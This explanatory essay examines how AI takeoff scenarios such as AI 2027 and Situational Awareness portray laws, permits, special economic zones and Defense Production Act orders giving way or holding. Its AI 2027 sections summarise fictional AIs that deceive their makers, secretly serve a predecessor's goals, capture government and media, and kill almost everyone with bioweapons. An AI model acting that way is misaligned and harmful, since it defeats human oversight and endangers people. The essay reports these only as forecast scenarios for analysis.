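# How published AI takeoff scenarios portray legal barriers falling or holding

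## What the scenarios are and what counts as a legal barrier

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, this happens within months or a few years. Since 2024, forecasters and researchers have published several takeoff scenarios, which describe, with dates, how such a period might unfold. Each scenario also includes a view of law, because an AI may be able to do a job that its owner has no legal right to use it for. Some authors expect governments to set rules aside once AI looks decisive. Others want governments to write stricter rules, and some critics of the idea of a fast takeoff expect existing law to keep slowing AI for decades.

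### How a takeoff would work, and where law meets it

The usual mechanism of takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough at programming and research to speed up work on their successors, which speed it up further. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) date the steps of this loop in *AI 2027*. A fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI that matches the best human coder in March 2027. By August it has one that can do all the thinking work of AI research, and by December it has a superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long each step would take if only humans improved the software, then shortened that time by the speed-up they expected from AI labour. They thought the year's progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. In *Situational Awareness*,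 Aschenbrenner (2024) describes the same loop more loosely, saying that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

Nearly all of this happens inside a company's own data centres, where the law does little to restrict it. A software firm does not ordinarily need anyone's permission to let an AI write its code, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain keeps a powerful model off the market and uses it for its own research. The law matters much more once AI, or something AI has designed, is used outside the company.

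A drug designed by an AI can't be sold until regulators approve it, even if it works. The nearest real case is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug with generative AI, announced on 9 September 2026 that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test that normally comes before a request for approval. The trial is designed for 320 patients at 47 hospitals and compares 52 weeks of treatment with a placebo, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026).

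The law causes only part of the wait. The trial measures how fast patients' lung capacity declines over a year, so it would take a year under any law. Scrapping the approval rule would let the company sell rentosertib at once, but doctors would still not know how well it works. The scenarios do not always distinguish legal delay from the time needed to find something out.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products, and both from diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across an economy. They say their argument for slow diffusion applies however fast AI methods improve. A reader can therefore accept a fast takeoff inside the laboratories and still doubt that hospitals, courts and roads would change at the same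 speed.

### Four kinds of legal barrier

A legal barrier is a law, licence, approval or liability rule that someone has to satisfy before building, selling or using AI or something AI has designed. The scenarios include four kinds of barrier, which slow different things.

Building rules cover land, construction and power, and include planning permits, environmental reviews and permission to put up transmission lines. They are the main exception to the point that law has little effect on the takeoff itself, because training and running large models takes enormous data centres. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs 6 gigawatts of peak power in 2026, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. In the real world, power plants and transmission lines on that scale need permits.

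Product rules, such as those for approving drugs and vehicles, determine what a company may put on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for AI in high-risk uses. Product rules normally include some test, which better AI can help a company pass.

That is less true of rules on who may act. A professional licence belongs to a person, who has usually sat an exam but has also trained under supervision and can lose the licence for misconduct. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very little evidence that it can practise law, and the score did not give it the right to do so. Where a statute requires a doctor's signature on a prescription, an AI cannot sign even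 if it outperforms every doctor.

Under liability rules, a company can launch a product without asking for permission in advance, but it pays if the product hurts someone. The company's lawyers and insurers may delay a launch because they decide the risk is too large. This delay is hard to observe because a product that a board quietly dropped usually leaves no record, unlike a refused drug application.

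One project often faces several of these barriers at once. A driverless taxi service may need approval for the vehicle, a permit to carry passengers, land for a charging depot and an insurer willing to cover crashes. Removing one requirement may change very little, so a scenario in which "the regulations" fall has to specify which ones. Some rules also fit the scheme badly. In *AI 2027*, bureaucracy and the procurement process slow the US Department of Defense's adoption of OpenBrain's systems in late 2026. Procurement rules bind only one buyer, but they matter a good deal when that buyer is the Pentagon.

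### How a barrier gives way, and what it means for one to hold

A company might want to build a robot factory in a state whose law requires a two-year environmental review. The review could stop being an obstacle in several ways.

The governor might grant a waiver, a decision not to apply the rule to a named project, place or period. The rule remains in force and still applies to the next factory. Or the company might move the project into a special economic zone, an area where the government suspends or replaces some national rules to attract or speed up investment. This exemption covers the zone, so any firm admitted there can use it.

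Repeal goes further, because the legislature removes the requirement for everyone. Preemption has a similar effect, because Congress displaces a state's law with a federal law on the same subject. The federal law may be stricter or weaker than the state's, or may replace it with almost nothing, so preemption can either increase or reduce protection.

State compulsion differs from the other cases because the government orders the factory to be built, overriding the owner's freedom to refuse and any rules that would normally protect that freedom. The American law that comes up most often is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president give national-defence orders priority and steer industrial production. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president might use the act to make AI companies accept government contracts and to control the supply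 of computing power. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) If the government controlled enough of that supply, the official project could go ahead while nobody outside it could train a leading model, even though the state had nationalized no company.

Finally, the company might build anyway, and no inspector or court might stop it. Non-enforcement leaves the text of the law unchanged, so it is the hardest of these changes to date or prove. It is also the least dependable for the company, because a new attorney general can start enforcing the rule again, and a bank asked to finance the factory will know that.

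A barrier holds as long as failing its test still stops the project. If regulators eventually approve rentosertib because of good trial results, the barrier will have held. A barrier also holds if a regulator hires more staff and halves its review time but still rejects bad applications. If the regulator cuts the review to a few days, in which nobody could realistically find a fault, the barrier has effectively fallen. Refusals and conditions are therefore better evidence of whether a barrier holds than review speed alone.

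### The main accounts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean on 3 April 2025. The forecast has two endings, in which governments eventually waive ordinary rules in special economic zones. The authors say that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for predictive accuracy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, is part forecast and part argument. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios also said that the 165-page work relies on a lot of speculation and projection. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through defence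 contracts and a joint venture with the companies rather than outright nationalization.

In their worldview essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, partly because law and institutions slow adoption.

The newest of the four, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026. It is a recommendation by Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. According to the project's announcement of *AI 2040*, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander,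 who did not sign this one but contributed some of the writing, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

Four people put their names to both *AI 2027*, in which governments waive rules, and Plan A, in which governments write much stricter ones. The two are consistent because *AI 2027* was their best guess about the future, and Plan A is what they would like to happen instead.

### Why genre matters

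Whether a scenario is a forecast or a proposal determines what would count as a mistake. *AI 2027* will have made a wrong forecast if no government ever relaxes its rules for AI in a special zone. Plan A is a proposal, and its authors do not expect governments to carry it out. If Washington and Beijing never sign a deal, they will have ignored the plan, which is a different kind of failure. But its authors do say that the effects shown after adoption are predictions, so a critic can ask whether the laws in the story would really work as described.

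Aschenbrenner is harder to classify as predictive or prescriptive. He describes his main claim in *The Project* as descriptive rather than normative, yet the same chapter argues that a government project is the only sane option. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, links to the essay series as one of many existing proposals for getting through the period, and calls for more concrete scenarios, both predictive and prescriptive. Aschenbrenner's forecast of state control may still be right even though he also favours it, but reasons for wanting state control do not make it more likely, and they are easy to confuse with reasons for expecting it.

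Forecasts of law also rest on thinner evidence than forecasts of technology. *AI 2027* says its story is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because the early part relies on trend lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. No such trend line exists for how a legislature treats a permit. *AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which is some evidence about how officials might behave, though people in an exercise do not face voters or courts. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the older essay's dated claims and found it more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

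The scenarios' details can also mislead. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving the particular goals of the AI in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, since any one specific guess is unlikely to be right. The same must be true of any particular zone or statute in a scenario. It is fairer to test the general expectation that rules give way under pressure than the exact way they do so in the story.

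Narayanan and Kapoor present the opposite difficulty, since a worldview is hard to disprove. They call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription, give no probabilities, and aim to describe the median outcome. They write that regulation limits the speed of AI in high-stakes fields now, expect this to continue, and mostly approve of it. One waiver would not refute them. A run of waivers in medicine or transport, followed by rapid adoption, would be strong evidence against their prediction, though their prescription could still be right.

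Other scenarios are planning exercises. The special report *AI National Security Scenarios* sets out a range of possible futures so that governments can assess and prepare for the most challenging ones. Such a report does not predict which future will happen, but it fails if events fall outside its range.

### Capability and forecasts in late 2026

For a while, events ran behind *AI 2027*. Its authors had chosen 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The forecasts then began to shorten, and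 in spring 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028.

The large change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

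All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The underlying estimate is loose. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration, and the authors' simpler extrapolations run from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The premise of the fast scenarios is still plausible despite this uncertainty.

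The forecast of a superhuman researcher is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much. A government that wanted to slow it would probably have to use law. Lifland and colleagues describe the later milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work. This milestone refers to ability, and a system that has just reached it will not yet have a licence to practise medicine.

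## AI 2027: rules waived in special zones

Governments in *AI 2027* start waiving rules only in 2028, when AI is ready to build factories and robots. Until then, the officials who could restrain OpenBrain decide not to.

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that seems to be deceiving its makers. In the race ending, they keep using it, and a later AI kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, they shut Agent-4 down and build a safer system. Both endings include special economic zones, so AI 2027 does not treat waivers as a result of the decision to keep using Agent-4.

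### Before the split

China creates the first special zone in AI 2027. In mid-2026 its government begins to nationalize AI research and sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The zone, which will house a huge data centre, receives more than 80% of the country's new AI chips. It brings chips, electricity and researchers together under tight security. AI 2027 does not mention the zone suspending any rule.

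In AI 2027, the Pentagon adopts OpenBrain's systems slowly in late 2026, even though it uses an "other transaction" agreement, a contract that avoids most of the usual procurement rules, and gives the work a high priority rating. The authors are not at all confident about this detail. If it is right, the legal shortcut removes only part of the delay, and the rest comes from the bureaucracy itself.

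In February 2027 OpenBrain shows the government Agent-2, a model it has not released to the public. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is now practically the only body that could stop it. AI 2027 argues in a footnote that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to do so. The White House can also do the company favours, such as cutting red tape and preempting state laws. When someone raises nationalization, the president listens to tech industry advisers and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract.

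Much of the later plot depends on that footnote, because if a court or a congressional committee could act within weeks, OpenBrain would need more than the president's goodwill.

OpenBrain has voluntarily agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but in May 2027 the British have no access to its strongest ones. No one has waived the commitment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release outside the company, and those models are still internal.

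In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors have fallen behind, and in July they push for immediate regulation to slow it down. OpenBrain already has enough support from the president to avoid this, and it responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best internal model. A week before the release, it gives the model to outside evaluators. One of them retrains it on public biological data and finds that it looks frighteningly good at helping amateurs design a bioweapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway, relying on its own safeguards, and *AI 2027* mentions no licence or approval that it needs first.

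The White House does tighten some rules in August 2027, strengthening export restrictions on chips and ordering OpenBrain to cut back its internet connections further. It also draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, has 10%. *AI 2027* concedes that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, but suggests that offering them a place in the project might secure their cooperation.

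Congress gets involved in October, after a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about Agent-4. Legislators subpoena administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the company's alignment team, and many say that stopping AI is their top priority. The scenario doesn't describe the subpoenas delaying any work. The administration amends OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The two endings split on this committee's vote, which is 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

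### The race ending

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4's aims. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom partly because it could lobby the government and help the company get through the bureaucracy. By the end of 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 convinces the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By the middle of the year, both countries have created networks of special economic zones for factories and laboratories, "where AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived". Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and displaced workers come for the high pay and take the AI's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end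 of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

Governments open more zones around the world in late 2029. By early 2030 the robots have filled those too, and the AI asks to expand into areas where people live. It easily gets permission because it has already captured government and the media. A few months later it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone. The legal procedure remains in place until nearly the end, although the officials running it no longer make independent decisions.

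Medicines are an exception in *AI 2027*, where most legal barriers fall. New ones arrive every week in 2028 and pass through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". *AI 2027* doesn't explain why FDA review still applies when factory rules are waived. One likely reason is that a zone can exempt a factory from local rules, but a medicine made there still has to go to patients in the rest of the country. Human trials also take time whatever the law requires. On this evidence, the barrier holds only partly, since the story never shows the FDA rejecting anything.

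### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the government uses its power much more forcefully. In November 2027, OpenBrain has lost ground by going back to a less capable model, and the president wants to protect its lead. He negotiates with the leaders of the other American AI companies, who agree to a form of soft nationalization in exchange for concessions. He then uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, as in the August plan.

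*AI 2027* explains in a footnote that this is politically and legally possible because the leaders cooperate. They do not sue, and they accept token payments instead of demanding astronomical sums. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. No court rules on the order, so the story is not evidence of whether the act would permit it.

Even if the chief executives agreed, others would have reasons to object. Shareholders of the five companies would lose valuable assets for a token price, and lenders and large customers might hold contracts that the order broke. AI 2027 does not discuss these groups. Buying off the executives could plausibly keep the five companies from suing, but the government would probably still face many other lawsuits.

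The zones arrive earlier in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. The United States and China announce them in February 2028 to let AIs build up a robot economy "without the usual red tape", and the zones are running by May. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories to convert. AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of America's car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month, and forecasts within the story put output at a million a month by the middle of the year.

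Some rules become stricter at the same time. The United States tightens export controls in December 2027 and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant controls, including location tracking. AI 2027 therefore does not portray race pressure as leading to general deregulation. In this ending, the state lifts restrictions on its own factories while adding others that hold back a rival.

By October 2028, cures for diseases are moving through the FDA at unprecedented speed, helped by "superintelligent Safer-4 bureaucrats", which are copies of OpenBrain's newest AI. AI 2027 earlier described the process as slow. The approval rule seems to remain in place, with AI doing more of the work of applying it.

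### Why the authors expect governments to agree

Scott Alexander explains the reasoning behind the zones in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, but warns that the opinions are his own. He imagines the first superintelligences running in data centres in an otherwise unchanged world. He expects them to get the money, factories and government support they need to transform the economy.

Money is probably the safest of these assumptions. Alexander thinks anyone offered a stake in a superintelligence would obviously take it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that America's biggest technology companies were already set to spend about $670 billion on computing power in 2026, around 2% of the country's GDP. The zones would need several times as much, but investors would also have a much more capable AI to invest in.

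When Alexander wrote in 2025, OpenAI could have bought a carmaker and its factories, because it was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. As a precedent for converting factories quickly, he cites Ford's Willow Run plant in the Second World War, which was building a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for it. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent managers do something similar in about a year. Alexander says he is sceptical of this step, but that his co-authors did their homework and he can object only on the basis of vague heuristics.

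Government support is the assumption that matters most for law, and Alexander's main argument for it is rivalry with China. He supposes that full automation would give a country 50% growth a year and a half-hearted version only 25%. If China is also close to superintelligence, he writes on Astral Codex Ten, delaying for more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide".

His own figures suggest that is too strong. After one year, the country growing at 25% would have an economy about a sixth smaller than it would have had at 50%. The gap would take nearly four years to reach two to one. That would give a government good reason to worry, but also time to hold a hearing or write a narrower exemption. The argument is much stronger if the faster country could turn a small lead into a decisive weapon. *AI 2027* assumes it could, but the growth figures alone do not show this.

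Alexander also argues that politics and persuasion are skills an AI can learn, and that a superintelligence better than people at every such skill would generally get what it wanted. Many readers find this the hardest part to believe. *AI 2027* responds that it depicts only ordinary lobbying done very well, and that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

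That reply is only partly convincing. Corporate lobbyists typically win plenty of exemptions, but they rarely get every rule lifted across a whole industrial region. *AI 2027* gives a better answer in its summary, where the AI uses the race with China as an excuse for wider deployment and finds this easy because it is "what the humans wanted to do anyways". On this account, fear of China is the main reason the rules are lifted, and the AI only has to encourage it.

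Alexander defends the zones briefly, on practical grounds. He calls them a natural solution when a few superintelligences face an economy built around human rules, because the government can give the AIs some land, even a random desert, and let them cover it with factories. He accepts that this would not work for everything, since the first robots would have to come from existing car plants in ordinary cities, perhaps with small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit. Those plants already have building permits, so the early stage may need fewer waivers than the story suggests.

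### The industrial explosion and the price of delay

The case for waivers gets stronger if a robot economy can build more of itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, calls this process an industrial explosion. Robots and factories make more robots and factories, so physical output grows without more human workers. *AI 2027* basically agrees with the report's treatment of this idea.

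In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages: AI first directs human labour, then fully autonomous robot factories take over, and finally nanotechnology allows still faster growth. They expect this process to start after the rapid improvement in AI software and to move more slowly. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology but abundant AI labour, self-replicating robots would double in around a year, rather than a month or a decade.

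Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, used standard data on what American industries buy from each other to work out how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour cost nothing. He concluded in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *AI 2027* also estimates a doubling time of about a year, based partly on the observation that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.

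Growth this fast would put pressure on any country that restrained it alone. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder discusses why competition makes such restraint unstable. If one country holds back its robot economy and another does not, the second soon has most of the world's industry and the military power that industry supports. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage and could lose the race to build AGI but still win the industrial race.

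Suppose two identical robot economies double every year, but one starts three years late because its owners are waiting for permits. At any later date, the late one will be one eighth the size of the other because it has missed three doublings. More generally, with a doubling time of T years, a delay of d years leaves an economy at 2^(−d/T) of the size it would otherwise have reached. Neither Forethought nor *AI 2027* makes this calculation, but it follows from their doubling times.

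| Doubling time | Size after a three-year delay, compared with no delay |
|---|---|
| 20 years (roughly the world economy today) | 90% |
| 6 years (the latest doubling of the world's robots) | 71% |
| 1 year (estimates for a robot economy) | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 1.6% |

A permit delay that leaves an ordinary economy a tenth smaller would leave a fast-growing robot economy seven eighths smaller. A law that permanently slows growth does even more damage than one that delays the start. If rules stretch the doubling time from one year to two, the regulated economy is one eighth the size of its unregulated rival after six years and one thirty-second after ten.

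In practice, these gaps would shrink because the leader would eventually run short of land, materials or energy, and the latecomer could then catch up. The latecomer might also buy robots from the leader or copy its designs. The one-eighth figure assumes that only one side waits. If both countries accept the same three-year delay, neither falls behind, so an agreement between them could in principle remove the pressure.

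Using the industrial explosion to argue for waivers raises a further difficulty. According to Forethought, Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. If so, a country could keep much of its law and still have an extremely fast-growing economy. The main threat to that growth would be rules that stop construction for years, and a government could speed up those procedures without suspending other rules.

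### How real zones compare

Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, is the most famous real example of a special economic zone. Leaders in Guangdong province asked Beijing for special treatment in the spring of 1979. In August 1980, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved regulations for Shenzhen and two other zones. The regulations allowed foreign investors to own factories outright, taxed company profits at 15% and let firms import production equipment and materials duty-free. Employers could hire workers on contracts and dismiss them. Other Chinese law continued to apply.

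Practice in special zones sometimes changed before the law did. In December 1987, Shenzhen publicly auctioned the right to use a piece of land, although China's constitution still prohibited such transfers. The following April, the legislature amended the constitution to allow them.

Shenzhen shows that a zone can transform an economy, and that a successful exemption can spread to the rest of the country. It also suggests that the timeline in *AI 2027* is very fast, since Beijing took more than a year to turn a proposal into a legal framework, while the zones in the slowdown ending go from announcement to working factories in about three months. According to official figures, Shenzhen's economy grew by about 21% a year between 1980 and 2019, doubling roughly every three years and eight months. A robot economy might well grow faster, because it would not have to wait for workers to migrate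 and learn. But Shenzhen started from a planned economy that had kept out most foreign business, so lifting a few rules released an unusual amount of growth.

The closest American idea is the "Special Compute Zones" that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed in early 2025. In these zones, companies could quickly build AI data centres of at least 5 gigawatts each, about 50 times larger than the biggest at the time. Suitable sites would include old coal plants and federal land, where local governments have limited control.

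The most important rule IFP wanted to ease was the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental analysis before any major federal action, including approval of a project on federal land. IFP wanted new exclusions from this review and the use of emergency procedures that the Defense Department had relied on during the Gulf War. It also proposed using a national-security exemption from the Endangered Species Act. The executive branch would do all this with existing powers, including the DPA, so Congress would not have to vote.

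In return, IFP's plan would require companies to protect their models against theft by foreign states. The zones in *AI 2027* have no such requirement. IFP's plan covers only some building rules and would leave most law alone, including the rules on selling medicines and the liability of companies that hurt people.

Like the scenario, IFP appeals to rivalry. It warned that Gulf states were courting AI companies with cheap energy and that the state-owned Bank of China had committed $140 billion to AI data centres. So the proposal is good evidence that serious policy advisers respond to race pressure as *AI 2027* predicts. It is weaker evidence that governments will go as far as they do in the story, because it is only a proposal and IFP asked for much less.

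Waiving environmental review would also leave many physical delays in place. IFP reported that a new transmission line takes ten years on average, partly because of permits and local opposition. But it reported too that the largest maker of gas turbines had sold out beyond 2030, and even a gas plant that already has its turbines takes about three years to build. In the race ending, almost everyone dies only about two years after the zones are created. The timeline in *AI 2027* therefore depends on its superintelligences overcoming the turbine shortage as well as the legal barriers.

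AI 2027 does not specify who would authorise its special zones or which rules they would suspend. An American president has no general power to suspend statutes in a chosen place, and the federal executive cannot cancel a state's building code or employment law on its own. Congress could preempt state law, but the scenario dismisses Congress as too slow and divided. The zones would therefore require either Congress to start acting quickly or a president to exceed his powers without being stopped.

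### Courts, voters and the end of the emergency

Sceptics of fast takeoff, as Alexander describes them on Astral Codex Ten, expect limited computing power to slow AI's improvement, and regulation and the time needed to build factories to slow its use. They think each small improvement has to spread through the economy before it can help produce the next, so the whole process takes decades.

AI 2027 responds mostly to the first bottleneck. It argues that AI researchers can use existing computers more efficiently, so superintelligence arrives in about a year, before the outside world has changed much. Regulators would then face a superintelligence all at once instead of a slightly better system every year. This argument does not show that permit requirements would then be waived, and for that AI 2027 relies on China and lobbying.

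Courts could be a bigger obstacle than AI 2027's footnote suggests. A full lawsuit takes years, but within weeks a judge can order a project to stop while the case continues. IFP noted that the first Trump administration lost many cases of a kind that administrations typically win, because it had rushed the process of withdrawing rules. But IFP also cited a Supreme Court case, *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, as a sign that courts may limit the remedies for skipping environmental review when national security is at stake. Such deference would help a zone for weapons factories much more than one for household robots, and the zones in AI 2027 make both.

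In AI 2027, most of the public wants AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is −35% in July 2027 and still about −20% in March 2028. In the slowdown ending, the zones are announced just before the presidential primaries, yet no candidate runs against them. AI 2027 attributes this to people becoming content once the economy booms and the government supports those who lose their jobs. The public AI in the scenario also has secret instructions to improve opinion of the technology. The explanation may be right about late 2028, when people have felt the economic benefits, but it does not explain why the zones last through the spring, when voters are still hostile.

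In the slowdown ending, the United States and China sign a treaty in July 2028, and the arms race begins to ease. This weakens the main reason for waiving the rules, but the factories keep multiplying. AI 2027 does not say whether the ordinary rules return.

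## Nationalization scenarios: the state takes charge of the AI companies

In *AI 2027*, the president gets most of what he wants from OpenBrain through contracts and favours, and uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) mainly on its competitors. In *Situational Awareness*, published ten months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the state a much larger role. He expects the US government to eventually direct the whole effort to build superintelligence.

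### Why Aschenbrenner expects a government project

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the US to respond to AI as late and as suddenly as it responded to Covid in 2020. In late February of that year, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The trigger for AI might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories. He thinks the mood in Washington will darken around 2026 or 2027 and that some kind of government project will be running by 2027 or 2028.

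Aschenbrenner's main reason is espionage. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He cites a security expert who estimated that even an all-out private effort would probably fail to keep the file from China if stealing it were China's top priority. He also thinks officials will refuse to leave such a powerful weapon under a chief executive's command. Company boards don't reassure him, because the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

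Safety is another reason. A laboratory that took three more months to test a model might lose its place to a competitor, while a single national project could give up some of its lead to be cautious. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation as an alternative in a fast takeoff because he expects the situation to change every week for a year, and thinks safety standards would take too long to get through a bureaucracy.

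He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect the army to employ AI researchers directly, though he allows that it might. The AI laboratories, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, and the laboratories would "voluntarily" merge into it (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products again, much as Boeing used what it had learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner.

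In Aschenbrenner's scenario, Congress funds the chips and power, at a cost he puts in the trillions of dollars, and acts as a check on the executive. He suggests in a footnote that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. He mentions the courts only in a list of institutions that have restrained American governments for centuries. No company, shareholder or neighbour of a data centre sues in his account, which is a serious omission because a judge might well be asked how voluntary the merger was.

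### The rules he would loosen and the rules he would tighten

Aschenbrenner wants far fewer legal restrictions on building power plants and data centres. He estimates that the largest training cluster in about 2030 would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. Natural gas could supply it, since forty drilling rigs could sink the roughly 1,200 wells needed in under a year, and large gas plants take about two years to build. He blames delays on permitting, utility regulation, federal rules for transmission lines and reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which together can stretch a project of a few years to a decade or more. He would exempt these projects from NEPA, override utility regulation and use federal powers to open up land and rights of way. Otherwise, he warns, companies will build in Middle Eastern autocracies that could seize the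 machines.

Aschenbrenner overstates the case when he calls the barriers to this construction "entirely self-made". He admits that building enough turbines would be the harder part, and turbine manufacturers have since sold out for years ahead.

He wants far more rules inside the laboratories. Researchers would need security clearances and work in rooms designed to stop eavesdropping, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases. He approves of export controls on chips but thinks they achieve little while the laboratories leak their methods. He accepts that security might slow research by 10%, but argues that the country would still be better off because protecting its secrets would preserve its lead.

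*Situational Awareness* treats race pressure as a reason to loosen some rules and add others. The rules it would loosen mostly protect outsiders, such as people living near a gas plant or households paying electricity bills, while the new rules would restrict AI researchers and foreign buyers.

Aschenbrenner also expects some ordinary law to survive superintelligence. He thinks economic growth could reach 30% a year or much more, but says that "arcane regulation" might still require lawyers and doctors to be human, and that society might obstruct the spread of robot factories. These barriers would slow overall GDP growth. He expects explosive growth wherever people remove them, and suggests that competition might force people to remove barriers to military production.

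Suppose professional rules, such as the licensing of lawyers and doctors, protected a quarter of the economy, and that quarter grew at 2% a year while the rest grew at 30%. Total growth in the first year would still be 23%, so this concession would hardly prevent a boom. The drag on growth would increase over time if the protected services became relatively expensive and took a larger share of spending. Patients might see little change at the clinic while the country's arms factories doubled their output.

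### Gladstone's plan and Convergence's list

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) goes into much more practical detail. Harris and Harris wrote it for Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, after a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. The report concentrates on what any government-backed project would need, and doesn't settle whether the state should own the laboratories.

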